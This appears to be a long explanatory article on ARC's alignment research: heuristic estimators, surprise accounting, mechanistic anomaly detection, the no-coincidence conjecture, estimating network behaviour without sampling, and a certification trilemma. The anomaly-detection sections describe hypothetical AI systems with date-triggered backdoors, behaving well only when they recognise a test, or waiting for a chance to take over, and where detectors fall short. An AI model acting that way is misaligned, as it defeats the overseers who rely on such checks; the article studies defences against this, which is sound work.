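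For a formula with 300 switches and 2,000 clauses in no apparent pattern, the expected number of satisfying settings is 2³⁰⁰ × (7/8)²⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻²⁶, so our best guess is that the search never turns on. This estimate takes one line of arithmetic, even though proving such claims is coNP-hard in general. But suppose the formula's writer secretly picked a setting and used only clauses that it satisfies. The search would turn on for that setting, and the estimate would be badly wrong until someone noticed how the clauses were chosen and revised it.

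### What a heuristic estimator should do

To formalize this kind of reasoning, Christiano and colleagues define a *heuristic estimator*. It is an efficient program that takes a formal expression X and a set of arguments π₁, …, πₙ, and returns a best guess Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ) for the value of X. A proof checker gives no verdict until someone supplies a valid proof. A heuristic estimator always gives an answer, and each argument may change it. They want it to have six properties:

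- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Estimates are linear, so Ẽ(aX + bY) = aẼ(X) + bẼ(Y) for any constants a and b.
- If there is a proof that X is at least 0, some corresponding argument keeps the estimate of X at 0 or above, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- Repeating or rearranging the arguments makes no difference.
- If the arguments give no reason to think that X and Y are related, then Ẽ(XY) = Ẽ(X)Ẽ(Y).

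In 2022 Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that satisfied all of these, and they could state the fourth and sixth only informally. One simple candidate returns the midpoint of the tightest bounds that anyone has proved for X. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, but their definitions are so complicated that nobody can prove anything else about them. The tightest proved bounds on the product AB are then 0 and 1, so the candidate estimates it at ½, although ¼ would be more sensible. It also gives ½ for A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). These four estimates add up to 2, but the four quantities always add up to 1.

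They deliberately did not require each valid argument to improve the estimate. If two overlooked correlations cancel out, for example, pointing out only one makes the estimate worse. This creates a risk in safety applications, because someone who chooses which arguments to submit might be able to steer the estimate. A thorough and impartial search for structure would reduce the risk, but it is hard to say when a search is thorough enough.

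The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since improved one of the paper's methods so that it outperforms sampling on wide networks with random weights (*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*). ARC has not yet extended the result to trained networks.

### Measuring an explanation in bits

ARC compares explanations using *surprise accounting*, which adds two quantities measured in bits, and the better explanation is the one with the smaller total. The first quantity is the surprise of the explanation itself, meaning how many details of the network had to turn out a particular way for it to hold. The second is how surprising the behaviour remains once we know the explanation.

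ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes eight inputs and always outputs TRUE. Its top and bottom halves are trees of the same shape that take the same eight inputs, and a final OR gate combines their outputs. The inputs can be set in 2⁸ = 256 ways. If each output were a coin toss, the chance of getting TRUE every time would be 1 in 2²⁵⁶, so the behaviour starts with 256 bits of surprise.

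| Structure pointed out so far | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Specifying that the last gate is an OR rather than an AND takes one bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so the remaining surprise drops to 256 × log₂(4/3), or 106.25 bits.

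The NOT gates also follow a pattern. The two halves have them in opposite positions in the first layer and in the same positions in later layers. Stating this takes 15 bits, one for each pair of corresponding positions. Corresponding wires then tend to carry opposite values, with a correlation of −1 in the first layer that halves with each layer, reaching −0.125 at the final gate. The final gate should therefore output TRUE about 78% of the time instead of 75%. This saves 15.08 bits, so the total hardly changes.

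The last pattern is that wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. There are seven such pairs. Since "not (A and B)" is the same as "(not A) or (not B)", the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half, so one of them is always TRUE and nothing surprising is left to explain. ARC had built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and deriving the bottom half from it, so there was probably no better explanation to find.

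The best explanation here is also a proof, but that won't always be true. For a cryptographic hash function, ARC expects that nobody can do better than treating the output as random.

Under the same accounting, ARC counts a lookup table as an explanation if no other explanation has a lower total. There may be no better way to explain why the Table returns the shortest routes than to go through its 2,450 stored routes. For the Searcher, one account of how it extends and compares routes covers every journey. The best explanations of the two would therefore be quite different, even though the networks' outputs are identical.

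### Flagging inputs that break the explanation

ARC's main proposed use for explanations is *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which it describes in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Suppose a model predicts what the security cameras in a vault will show. On a trusted set of examples, whenever the predicted images show a diamond in the vault, the diamond is really there. The model's internal reason for predicting a steady image might be that the diamond's atoms stay in place and keep reflecting light in the same way. Now suppose that on a new input, the model predicts that a thief will swap the diamond for a perfect-looking fake between two frames. The predicted images are unchanged, but the usual reason for them no longer applies because the atoms are different. A detector could flag the input on that basis, without any concept of theft.

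The researchers who found planning in chess and Sokoban networks had to guess what a plan would look like before finding it. Mechanistic anomaly detection would avoid this, since it only needs an explanation of the network's ordinary behaviour. In the gated route-finder, the explanation might be that the gate has always been 0, so every route has come from the Table. The first input that sets the gate to 1 breaks this explanation. Checking the gate on a given input takes one run of the network, but deciding in advance whether any such input exists is NP-hard.

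But the warning comes only when the dangerous input arrives. ARC suggests taking the system offline and retraining it on that input, but accepts that this may be inadequate in some high-stakes situations. It also suggests testing the idea in practice by having an attacker plant a backdoor in a network and a defender try to recognise the inputs that trigger it. ARC expects recognising these inputs to be far easier than checking a network for backdoors without seeing any of them.

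Mark Xu, who helped develop the proposal, described a harder case in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan. An AI checks the date every day and behaves well if it is earlier than day 50, but training covers only the first 40 days. Any good explanation of why the AI behaved well in training must include the fact that the check always gave the same result. On day 50 the result changes, so the explanation fails and the detector raises an alarm, whatever the AI was about to do.

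But many harmless things change too. A model that has only seen dates up to 2023 will eventually encounter 2024. When new inputs come from the same distribution as the trusted ones, Xu proposes flagging every novelty. With a million trusted examples, something new should appear in only about one in a million inputs, so few would be flagged. For new kinds of situations, he hopes that old reasoning applied to new material will count as the same mechanism. For example, a network that adds larger numbers than it has ever seen, using the method it learned in training, should not be flagged.

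Filan pointed out that this could allow too much. If an AI is always waiting for a chance to take over, then at a high enough level of description it is still reasoning as usual when the chance comes. Xu called the objection extremely valid. The explanation has to be detailed enough to exclude the takeover and general enough to include ordinary competence, and nobody has yet defined the right level of detail.

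### The no-coincidence conjecture

None of this can work unless explanations exist. ARC's confidence that they do comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's proposal that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. If 3s made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find out why. The reason need not be a proof. For instance, primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 are in a certain sense more common than primes that leave remainder 1. Mathematicians have a good heuristic explanation for this bias, but they can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

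Gowers's principle is too vague to prove or refute, so ARC made a precise version for a particular kind of circuit. A *reversible* circuit consists of gates that never send two different inputs to the same output, so the whole circuit merely permutes its possible inputs. Let C be a reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits, and let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. The *computational no-coincidence conjecture* states that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which receives a circuit C and an advice string π, such that:

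1. For every C that has the property P, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept.
2. For 99% of random reversible circuits, no such π exists.

ARC doesn't think the exact definition of "random" matters much, but gives one for concreteness. The circuit has n² layers of n gates. Each gate acts on three randomly assigned wires and is equally likely to be any of the 8! = 40,320 reversible functions on three bits.

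To see why P would be an outrageous coincidence, suppose the circuit acts like a completely random permutation. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, because the other 2n bits are free. Each of them produces an output ending in n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ. If we treat these events as independent, the probability that none of them happens is

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

When n is 10, there are about a million such inputs, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing ten final zeros, so we would expect 1,024 of them to do so. The probability that none do is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

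Real circuits have the property more often than that, since some have a structure that guarantees it. For example, one of the last n wires might pass straight through the circuit, changed only by an odd number of NOTs. If it starts as 0, it always ends as 1, so P holds. A random three-bit gate either preserves or negates a given wire with probability 1/35, so with n = 10, a given wire passes through all 100 layers this way in about one in 10¹⁵⁵ circuits. This is still about 10²⁹⁰ times more likely than getting P by chance. If we came across a random circuit of this size with the property, we should be very confident that it had some such structure.

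The conjecture goes further, because it covers every circuit with property P. At n = 10, there are more than 10⁴⁶⁰⁰ random circuits of the kind ARC describes, so a tiny fraction of them should have P by accident. But the number of circuits grows much more slowly than the odds against P. At n = 20, there are fewer than 10⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ circuits, and the chance that a given circuit has P by accident is about 10⁻⁴⁵⁵⁰⁰⁰. For large n, we wouldn't expect even one circuit to have P without a reason.

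### Why the conjecture allows mistakes

The 99% figure separates the conjecture from a much less plausible claim. ARC shows with a short construction that deciding whether a circuit has P is coNP-hard. The construction turns any circuit C with n input bits and one output bit into a reversible circuit C′ that takes three n-bit strings x, y and z. C′ leaves all three strings unchanged if C(x) = 1, and flips every bit of z if C(x) = 0.

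Suppose z is all zeros. If C(x) = 1, the output still ends in n zeros, so C′ lacks the property. If C(x) = 0, the output ends in n ones. C′ therefore has P exactly when no x makes C output 1, or in other words when C is unsatisfiable. (ARC's own footnote has "satisfiable" here, which is a slip. The construction gives the opposite, and that is also what coNP-hardness requires.)

If the 99% were raised to 100%, V would never accept a circuit that lacks property P. Every circuit with the property would then have a short proof of it that V could check in polynomial time. Any problem in coNP can be translated into a question about P, so every "yes" instance of a coNP problem would also have a short proof, and NP would equal coNP. Most complexity theorists believe that the two classes differ, and so does ARC.

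The 99% requirement allows V to be wrong about an enormous number of circuits, provided they make up at most 1% of random circuits. The circuits C′ that encode hard formulas do not resemble random circuits, so V can accept all of them without working out which formulas are satisfiable. It only has to recognise structure that might lead to P. One suggestion in the discussion of ARC's post is that V could begin by accepting any circuit with unusual proportions of different gates.

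ARC also gives an example where a circuit's structure doesn't determine whether it has P. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the remaining 2n with no discernible pattern. Only the middle n bits matter, so there are 2ⁿ relevant cases instead of 2²ⁿ. The chance that none of them gives an output ending in n zeros is (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2ⁿ), which is about 1/e, or 37%. Some of these circuits will have P and others won't. V may be unable to tell which, so the fact that the first n bits are unchanged has to be enough for V to accept.

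This lets the conjecture avoid worst-case hardness, but it also limits how useful the conjecture would be to a developer. If V accepts, the property is no longer an outrageous coincidence, but it may still be false, so acceptance would not be enough to certify that a hidden search never activates. In addition, the 1% error rate applies to random circuits rather than trained networks.

### How ARC chose the statement

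ARC first tried a version about counting triangles in random graphs. Each graph has three groups of n points and random links between the groups, with about n^1.5 triangles on average. A graph with more than roughly n^1.75 triangles would be an outrageous coincidence. ARC proved that such graphs always have advice that a fast verifier can check, but decided the setting was too simple for the result to mean much. Two other researchers extended the proof to polygons and to a matrix quantity called the permanent, so ARC moved on to circuits.

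The next version concerned ordinary circuits with n input bits and one output bit, and the coincidence was that the circuit always outputs 1. This version failed because many natural kinds of random circuit nearly always compute a constant, so the property isn't surprising. A verifier could also succeed without advice by running the circuit on a few random inputs and accepting if every output is 1. ARC then considered circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits that never output all zeros. Sampling no longer works, because the all-zeros output might be too rare to find, but random circuits of this kind still don't behave like random functions. Reversible circuits appear to fix both problems. ARC says it isn't attached to the conjecture's exact wording and would revise it if someone found a trivial way to satisfy it.

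The same difficulty arises for neural networks, where we can call a behaviour a coincidence only if we know what a random network would do. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, worked out when a wide network with random weights behaves like a random function. They tracked how the correlation between the network's responses to two different inputs changes from layer to layer. Each unit applies a simple nonlinear function, called the activation function, to its input. With suitably scaled weights, the correlation shrinks towards zero exactly when this function's average output is zero for inputs drawn from a standard bell curve.

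ReLU fails this test because its output is never negative. If two inputs have a correlation of 0 at one layer, their correlation is 1/π (about 0.32) at the next layer and about 0.49 at the layer after that, and it keeps rising towards 1. A deep random ReLU network therefore responds to different inputs in much the same way. Subtracting a constant from ReLU fixes this, and the S-shaped function tanh passes without change.

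For networks that pass, Dunbar and Aaronson propose replacing P with a new coincidence, that no input in a given set produces an output whose entries are all negative. Each of the n entries should be negative half the time, so a single input has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing such an output, just as in ARC's circuits. The result relies on an approximation for wide networks, and for most activation functions the width has to grow exponentially with the depth. It also describes networks before training, so it supplies the baseline for a network version of the conjecture but no evidence that the conjecture is true.

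### Can anyone settle it?

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have proved or refuted the conjecture, and there are reasons to expect this to continue. If NP equaled coNP, there would be a verifier that made no mistakes, and the conjecture would be true. Refuting it would therefore prove that NP ≠ coNP, and hence that P ≠ NP, as the forum post *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* points out. The post also shows that, under an extra assumption, one could raise the 99% as close to 100% as one likes, though the advice and the verifier's running time might grow very quickly. Its author suspects the conjecture is false.

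A commenter on ARC's post pointed out another obstacle to refuting the conjecture. Suppose someone found an infinite family of circuits and proved that they all have P. That proof could serve as the advice, so the family would not be a counterexample. A refutation would therefore have to show that counterexamples exist without identifying any that we can prove have P. ARC also thinks that the conjecture, if true, is probably independent of the standard axioms of mathematics, and so can't be proved from them, because they can't rule out that some circuit has P by luck. It would still be possible to find a particular verifier that seems to work.

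There is little evidence about the conjecture. ARC reports that in its experiments with small reversible circuits, those with P had a very obvious reason for it. This agrees with the arithmetic above, where simple structure is a much more likely cause than accident. But a small circuit has little room for complicated structure, so the experiments are weak evidence about large ones. ARC also reports that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

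Some critics reject the principle behind it because they think most truths about computations are arbitrary. If a certain simple program stops after exactly 100 steps, they see no better explanation than that someone ran it and it did. Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, replies that such facts are not coincidences in the relevant sense. If it takes 10 bits to specify a program, there are 1,024 candidates, and about ten of them will show any given one-in-a-hundred behaviour by chance, so those ten need no explanation. The principle applies only when a behaviour is much too rare for the number of candidates to account for, as with P.

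This answers the example well, but it doesn't establish that large circuits always have structure that fits into a short piece of advice. ARC also concedes that V could work with advice that doesn't describe the circuit's structure in any natural sense. In that case, the formal conjecture would be true without supporting the idea that motivated it. In August 2026, Christiano presented a formal version of his broader conjecture, which is not limited to reversible circuits, along with early work on simple systems.

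### Explanations that exist but stay hidden

The conjecture promises that suitable advice exists. It doesn't promise that anyone can find it.

The obfuscated route-finders show how wide this gap can be. Suppose someone obfuscates the Searcher, and we want to explain why the scrambled circuit always returns the shortest route. The original Searcher and the obfuscator's random choices together form a short explanation. A verifier can use those choices to confirm that the circuit came from the Searcher, and then examine the readable original. But if the obfuscation is secure, no efficient method can recover this explanation from the circuit alone.

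When ARC proposed mechanistic anomaly detection, it said that finding explanations seemed quite difficult and had a good chance of being impossible. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano considers it very likely that explanations exist but puts the chance of being able to find them below 50%.

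## Estimating a network's behaviour from its weights instead of by sampling

Even if people could find explanations of large networks, they would need a way to tell which ones were good enough. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center adopted a practical test, described in its paper *Competing with sampling* (2025). The test is that an estimate of a network's average behaviour calculated from its weights should be at least as accurate as one from running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation.

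The average output cannot show whether a network searches, but the same methods can estimate the average of an internal value, such as the gate in the gated route-finder.

### Three rare conditions

ARC's intended application is safety training. Developers could build a catastrophe detector, a program that reads a model's output and returns 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if not. They could then train the model to lower the detector's average score, while a second process looks for kinds of input that raise it. They need to know the average score to do this, but it is hard to measure when catastrophes are rare.

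Suppose the detector returns 1 only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, all three hold for one input in 10¹⁸, so it would take about 10¹⁸ random samples to find one such input. Someone who has learned from the network's structure that the conditions are independent can estimate each one's probability with about a million samples and multiply the results, which takes about 3 million samples in total.

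This method saves samples only if the three conditions are independent. If they occurred together once in a billion inputs, the estimate would be too low by a factor of a billion, and 3 million samples would probably not reveal the error. The evidence for independence therefore has to come from the network's structure.

### The matching sampling principle

If we average the outputs of N random runs, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. We write N as 1/ε², so a smaller ε means more runs and a more accurate estimate. For example, ε = 0.01 means 10,000 runs, and the typical error for an evenly split yes-or-no output is then half a percentage point.

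ARC conjectures that a method based on structure can always do as well. Let M be an architecture and θ its weights, so that M_θ is a particular network, and let the network take two strings of bits, c and x. The *matching sampling principle* states that for every architecture M there is an estimator G, such that for all weights θ there is an explanation π, at most a constant number of times as long as θ, such that for every ε > 0:

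1. G(θ, π, c, ε) takes at most a constant times as long as 1/ε² runs of M_θ.
2. E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].
3. G is mechanistic.

Here E_c and E_x are averages over random c and x, and Var_x is the variance over x. The second condition requires G's squared error, averaged over c, to be no larger than the error expected from sampling. The same estimator has to work for every network with a given architecture. The explanation can depend on the network's weights, but it has to be fixed before anyone chooses c or ε.

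An earlier version of the principle had no c, so the explanation could simply contain the network's average output, and the estimator could copy it. With c, there is a separate answer for each value of c. In the route-finder, c could be the pattern of road closures and x the journey, and the question could be what share of journeys cross the old bridge for a given pattern. An explanation about as long as the network's weights can't list the answers for all of the roughly 10³⁰ patterns, so it has to contain something that helps with patterns in general.

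The principle only requires accuracy on average over c, because c might encode a program for the network to run. Since π can't depend on c, accuracy for every c would require estimating the behaviour of the most difficult programs with no explanation of them.

### What "mechanistic" rules out

The principle would be trivial without the third condition, because random sampling satisfies the first two. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but uses it to mean roughly that the estimator deduces its answer from the network's structure. Suppose a simple analysis of a network with n input bits suggests an average output of 0, but the network returns 1 on each of 100 inputs tested. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would return 100/2ⁿ, because it would account for those 100 inputs but nothing in its analysis implies that the others are similar.

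In 2026 ARC stated this as a rule that an estimator should never assume behaviour it hasn't seen resembles behaviour it has. The rule covers a network's parts as well as its outputs, so two neurons whose activations rise and fall together on 100 samples don't count as correlated until something in the structure explains why. An estimator may still choose at random which inputs to examine. For example, suppose each number up to 2³⁰ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the goal is to estimate the average score. If the scores of 1,000 randomly chosen numbers add up to 40, sampling gives an estimate of 0.04. An estimator that treats the scores as unrelated coin tosses divides 40 by 2³⁰ instead, which gives about 0.00000004. The second estimate is much closer to the true average, since mathematicians have proved that the two scores are about equally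 common.

The rule is strict because the inputs people try would be unrepresentative if a network behaved well only when it recognised a test. But ARC relies on its own judgment about which methods obey the rule, so nobody can prove or refute the principle as it stands.

### Why matching is only a first step

Sampling works for any network, and the reason to expect a mechanistic estimator to match it resembles the reasoning behind the no-coincidence conjecture. If an estimate is badly wrong, some structure must be responsible, and the explanation can describe that structure. ARC gives the small example of the circuit (x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃). An estimator that treats the two brackets as independent gives an average output of 1/16, but the true average is 1/8 because both brackets contain x₂. If the explanation includes this fact, the estimator can correct the error without running the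 circuit.

Some of a network's behaviour may have no explanation. If only 10 of a circuit's 100 input bits affect its output, the circuit might return 1 for 49% of the 1,024 settings of those bits by chance. The explanation then only needs to identify the 10 bits, and the estimator can check the settings itself. If it has time to check only 512 of them, it will do slightly better than sampling. This is why ARC does not expect to beat sampling everywhere.

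An estimator that only matches sampling can still miss rare catastrophes, though. If an event has probability p, an estimate of zero has a squared error of p², while the principle allows about ε²p. Zero is therefore acceptable whenever p is below ε², which is when sampling would probably miss the event too. In the example with three conditions, an estimator with time for a million runs could return 0 instead of 10⁻¹⁸ and still meet the bound. The principle does not guarantee anything better, but ARC hopes that an estimator good enough to match sampling on every network will greatly outperform it on trained ones, which have much more structure to exploit.

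### Random half-spaces

The first case ARC solved was estimating, for k given random directions in n-dimensional space, the probability that a random point lies on the positive side of all of them. This is also the probability that a single layer of k ReLU units with random weights outputs only zeros. Treating the directions as unrelated gives 1/2ᵏ, but the true value depends on the directions. For two directions, it is about 1/2 if they nearly coincide and almost zero if they are nearly opposite.

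ARC's algorithm adds the directions one at a time. It starts with a function that equals 1 everywhere and multiplies it by a function that is 1 on the positive side of the first direction and 0 on the other. It then replaces the result with the closest polynomial of degree at most d, and repeats both steps for each remaining direction. Finally, it calculates the exact average of the last polynomial. More computing time allows a higher degree. The degree d is the largest whole number for which nᵈ is at most 1/ε². In 100 dimensions, with the time that a million samples would take, d is 3.

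The same approach estimates the share of settings that satisfy a random formula like the one that controls the gated route-finder, if each literal is chosen uniformly at random. It also estimates the permanent of a random matrix of 1s and −1s. None of these estimates needs an explanation π, because the directions, literals and entries are random rather than trained or selected.

### Cumulant propagation in random networks

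A *multilayer perceptron* (MLP) is a feedforward network in which every unit receives the outputs of all the units in the previous layer. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm for MLPs with random weights. The algorithm uses a given network's weights to estimate that network's average output when its inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution, or bell curve.

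It does so by keeping track of *cumulants*, numbers that summarise how a set of random quantities vary, separately and together. The first-order cumulant κ(X) is the mean of X. The second-order cumulant κ(X, Y) is the covariance, E[XY] − E[X]E[Y], which is the variance when X and Y are the same. In general, the average of a product equals a sum over all the ways to divide its factors into groups, where each way contributes the product of its groups' cumulants. For three quantities this gives

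E[XYZ] = κ(X, Y, Z) + κ(X, Y)κ(Z) + κ(X, Z)κ(Y) + κ(Y, Z)κ(X) + κ(X)κ(Y)κ(Z),

which defines the third-order cumulant κ(X, Y, Z). Cumulants of order three and above are all zero for a Gaussian distribution, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one.

The algorithm, called *cumulant propagation*, keeps cumulants up to some order K:

1. Start with the inputs, which have variance 1 and no other non-zero cumulants.
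2. At each layer of weights, calculate the cumulants of the weighted sums. This step adds no error, because the cumulants of a weighted sum are weighted sums of the original cumulants.
3. At each activation function, approximate the function by a polynomial and use it to estimate the new cumulants.
4. Repeat until the last layer, and return the mean.

For example, a ReLU unit whose input is a standard Gaussian has an average output of 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. If a unit in the next layer gives weights of 0.5 and −0.2 to two such outputs, its average input is about 0.12. To find its average output, the algorithm also needs the variance of that input and some of its higher cumulants, because the outputs of ReLU units are not Gaussian.

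This works best in wide networks, where each unit's input is nearly Gaussian because it sums many weakly related values. A unit's cumulants with itself, unlike those linking different units, do not shrink as the network gets wider, so the algorithm has to treat them more carefully. When Wu and colleagues left out this treatment and a related correction, extra width no longer reduced the error.

Two theorems compare cumulant propagation with sampling for networks with a fixed number of layers, width n and polynomial activation functions. A single run of such a network takes about n² steps, so sampling reaches a squared error of order ε² in about n²/ε² steps. The first theorem is that cumulant propagation does equally well, as long as ε shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. The second is that if ε² is also no larger than about 1/n², a version that stores the cumulants more compactly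 takes only about n/ε² steps, which is fewer than sampling by a factor of about n. In both theorems the squared error is an average over random weights, so a few networks could have much larger errors.

The experiments used ReLU networks, which the theorems do not cover. At width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with 2 hidden layers, and by 10 to 100 with 4. With 8 hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the current code does less well when measured by running time.

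Cumulant propagation also did well on rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of a 4-layer network so that its average output became the probability of exceeding a high threshold. With enough compute for 5,695 samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for any probability below about 1 in 5,700. With the same compute, cumulant propagation had a relative error of under 30% for probabilities of about 1 in 570,000. This is much better than sampling, though only for networks with random weights.

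### A trained second layer

A first step towards trained networks is a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which the first layer of weights stays random and gradient descent trains the second. Cumulant propagation may fail here because it assumes that high-order cumulants are small enough to drop. Suppose 10,000 hidden units each contribute a negligible effect. If the second layer's weights have random signs, the combined effect is typically about 100 times as large as one unit's. But training could produce signs that make all the effects add up, making the total 10,000 times as large as one unit's.

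ARC instead approximates the network, up to its final activation function, by a polynomial in the inputs. It arranges the coefficients of each degree in a multidimensional table, and an infinite sum of products of these tables gives the cumulants of the polynomial's output. The explanation π supplies the tables, which are small enough to include as long as the hidden layer has more than 1/ε² units. Brute force can approximate the sum if the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, but the problem is unsolved for layers that are merely large. In late 2025 ARC reported substantial progress but no complete solution, and Wu and colleagues still listed trained MLPs as an open problem in May 2026.

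### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

Cumulant propagation has trouble with deep networks, even when their weights are random. In May 2026 ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd opened a competition to improve on it. Each entry is a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average output of every unit, within a fixed budget of arithmetic operations. An entry's score is its squared error for the last layer multiplied by the share of the budget it used, with any share below a half counted as a half. The lowest score wins. Sampling is allowed, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid it.

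A warm-up round used 8 layers. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced an increase to 32, and the second phase changed the networks again:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers | 32 | 16 |
| Weights | 2.1 million | 16.8 million |
| Operations allowed per network | 2.7 × 10¹¹ | 2.2 × 10¹² |
| Layers divided by width | 1/8 | 1/64 |

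AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling, and that the organisers made the networks wider and shallower to help methods like cumulant propagation. Plain sampling gains little from this change, because the budgets in both phases allow roughly 65,000 ordinary runs of the network. Cumulant propagation could gain much more. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. L/n is 8 times smaller in Phase 2, so for K = 3 this bound is 8³ = 512 times lower. A win for mechanistic methods in Phase 2 would therefore support the theory about wide networks, but it would not overturn the Phase 1 result for deep ones.

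As of early October 2026, AIcrowd does not appear to have published official results for either phase. It was still re-evaluating the Phase 1 entries on fresh networks when Phase 2 opened, and Phase 2 entries close on 17 October. The most detailed source available is *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the methods that competitors chose to describe. In one competitor's tests, ARC's third-order method beat sampling by a factor of 46 at 4 layers but only 1.3 at 32, where it was also unstable. The fourth-order version ran out of memory. In another analysis, the same competitor found that errors in the estimated means neither grow nor fade from one layer to the next, so they accumulate over all 32.

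Several competitors got better results by combining sampling with cumulant-style methods. One sampled the network and recorded the activations at layer 6, where cumulant-style methods can estimate the true averages fairly well. If the sampled averages there were too high, the final estimate was probably off in a related way, and the program could correct for it. This improved accuracy by a factor of about 2.4. However, the survey is informal, and the leading competitors had not published their methods.

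### One estimator for every program

The matching sampling principle covers every architecture, including a universal Turing machine, which can run any program it receives as data. Here θ is the program, which ARC stops after a million steps. If the principle holds, a single estimator can estimate the average output of any such program, given an explanation whose length is at most a constant multiple of the program's length.

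A solution to this one case would solve all the others. Any network can be rewritten as a program that contains its weights and instructions for running its architecture. The instructions have a fixed length, so the program is only slightly longer than the weights, and the universal estimator can take it as input. (The step limit has to be high enough for the program to finish.)

Rice's theorem does not forbid this when there is a time limit and a finite number of inputs, because the exact average is then computable, though computing it could take far too long. Averaging over c eases that difficulty. If c encodes a program, the estimator is allowed to be badly wrong about programs designed to defeat it, as long as they are rare enough among random programs.

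The principle is still very ambitious. In one version, c is a random program that the estimator must analyse without an explanation. Every possible program has some chance of being chosen, so the average error can approach zero only if the error for each program does. Given enough time, the estimator must therefore find whatever structure matters in any program. ARC sees random recurrent networks as a possible route to the general case. These networks use the same weights at every step, so interesting structure can arise by chance far more often than in random MLPs.

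### The distance to a trained transformer

ARC has not solved the estimation problem even for transformers with random weights, and trained weights are a larger obstacle. Wu and colleagues tried training a small network by gradient descent on their own estimates instead of on samples. A network of width 8 learned to imitate a random network of width 16, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. They suggest this may be because their estimates have good guarantees only while the weights are random. According to ARC, good estimates are hard to obtain even for tiny trained networks.

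For a trained network, the estimator would need an explanation of the structure that training added. In 2026 ARC said it did not fully understand any non-trivial example of turning such structure into advice for an estimator. The researcher who wrote this added that continued failure on simple examples would be a huge red flag.

The distribution of inputs is also hard to specify. A Gaussian distribution has a simple formula, but the text that people send to a language model does not, and developers know it only through examples. ARC would accept learning the input distribution from these samples, and would then calculate mechanistically how the model responds to it. It accepts sampling here because, in its view, training may have shaped a model to fool people, but nothing has done the same to the world's data. ARC had spent very little time on this.

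The proposal for trained networks is to start with an estimate for the random initial weights and update it at each training step. This would require a record of the training run as well as the finished weights.

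## The view that one should give up a requirement instead

If no detector can be perfect, a developer can still choose where an imperfect one falls short. Agarwal organizes this choice around three requirements for a procedure that certifies networks as aligned:

- *Soundness*: it never certifies a misaligned network.
- *Generality*: it certifies every aligned network, and its certificates cover every possible input.
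- *Tractability*: it runs in time polynomial in the size of the network.

Agarwal's trilemma is that no procedure meets all three requirements, though for each pair, some procedure meets both. For the gated route-finder, "aligned" could mean that it always returns the shortest route. This is true only if the module that searches for the fastest route never changes the output.

### Three barriers, one of them sufficient

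Agarwal gives a separate argument for each pair of requirements. A sound and general procedure has to be right about every network. This is NP-hard for ReLU networks and undecidable for Turing-complete systems, so the procedure can't be tractable.

The argument that a sound and tractable procedure can't be general relies on symmetry. Reordering the neurons in a layer, and the next layer's weights to match, changes the internal activations but not the function. A layer of 512 neurons has about 10¹¹⁶⁶ orderings. Agarwal argues that two networks with the same function can differ in alignment, and that a sound procedure must return the same result for both, so it will be wrong about one of them.

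Finally, a general and tractable procedure can test only finitely many inputs in the time available. Two networks can agree on all of these inputs and differ on others, so the procedure can't be sound.

The hardness argument is enough by itself, because if P differs from NP, known results imply that a sound and general procedure is never tractable, which is equivalent to the trilemma. The other two arguments have problems. The symmetry argument requires alignment to differ between networks with the same function, but the theorem also assumes that alignment depends only on the function, and no property satisfies both conditions. Much of the evidence for the symmetry argument concerns networks that agree during training and diverge later, such as game-playing agents that learned to reach the end of a level instead of the coin that was always there. Those networks compute different functions.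 The proof also never uses tractability, so if it worked, it would rule out the slow but sound and general procedures that Agarwal describes elsewhere in the paper.

The argument from finite testing assumes that the procedure gets information about a network only by running it. A procedure that reads the weights can cover infinitely many inputs at once, for example by detecting that the last step clips every output to between 0 and 1.

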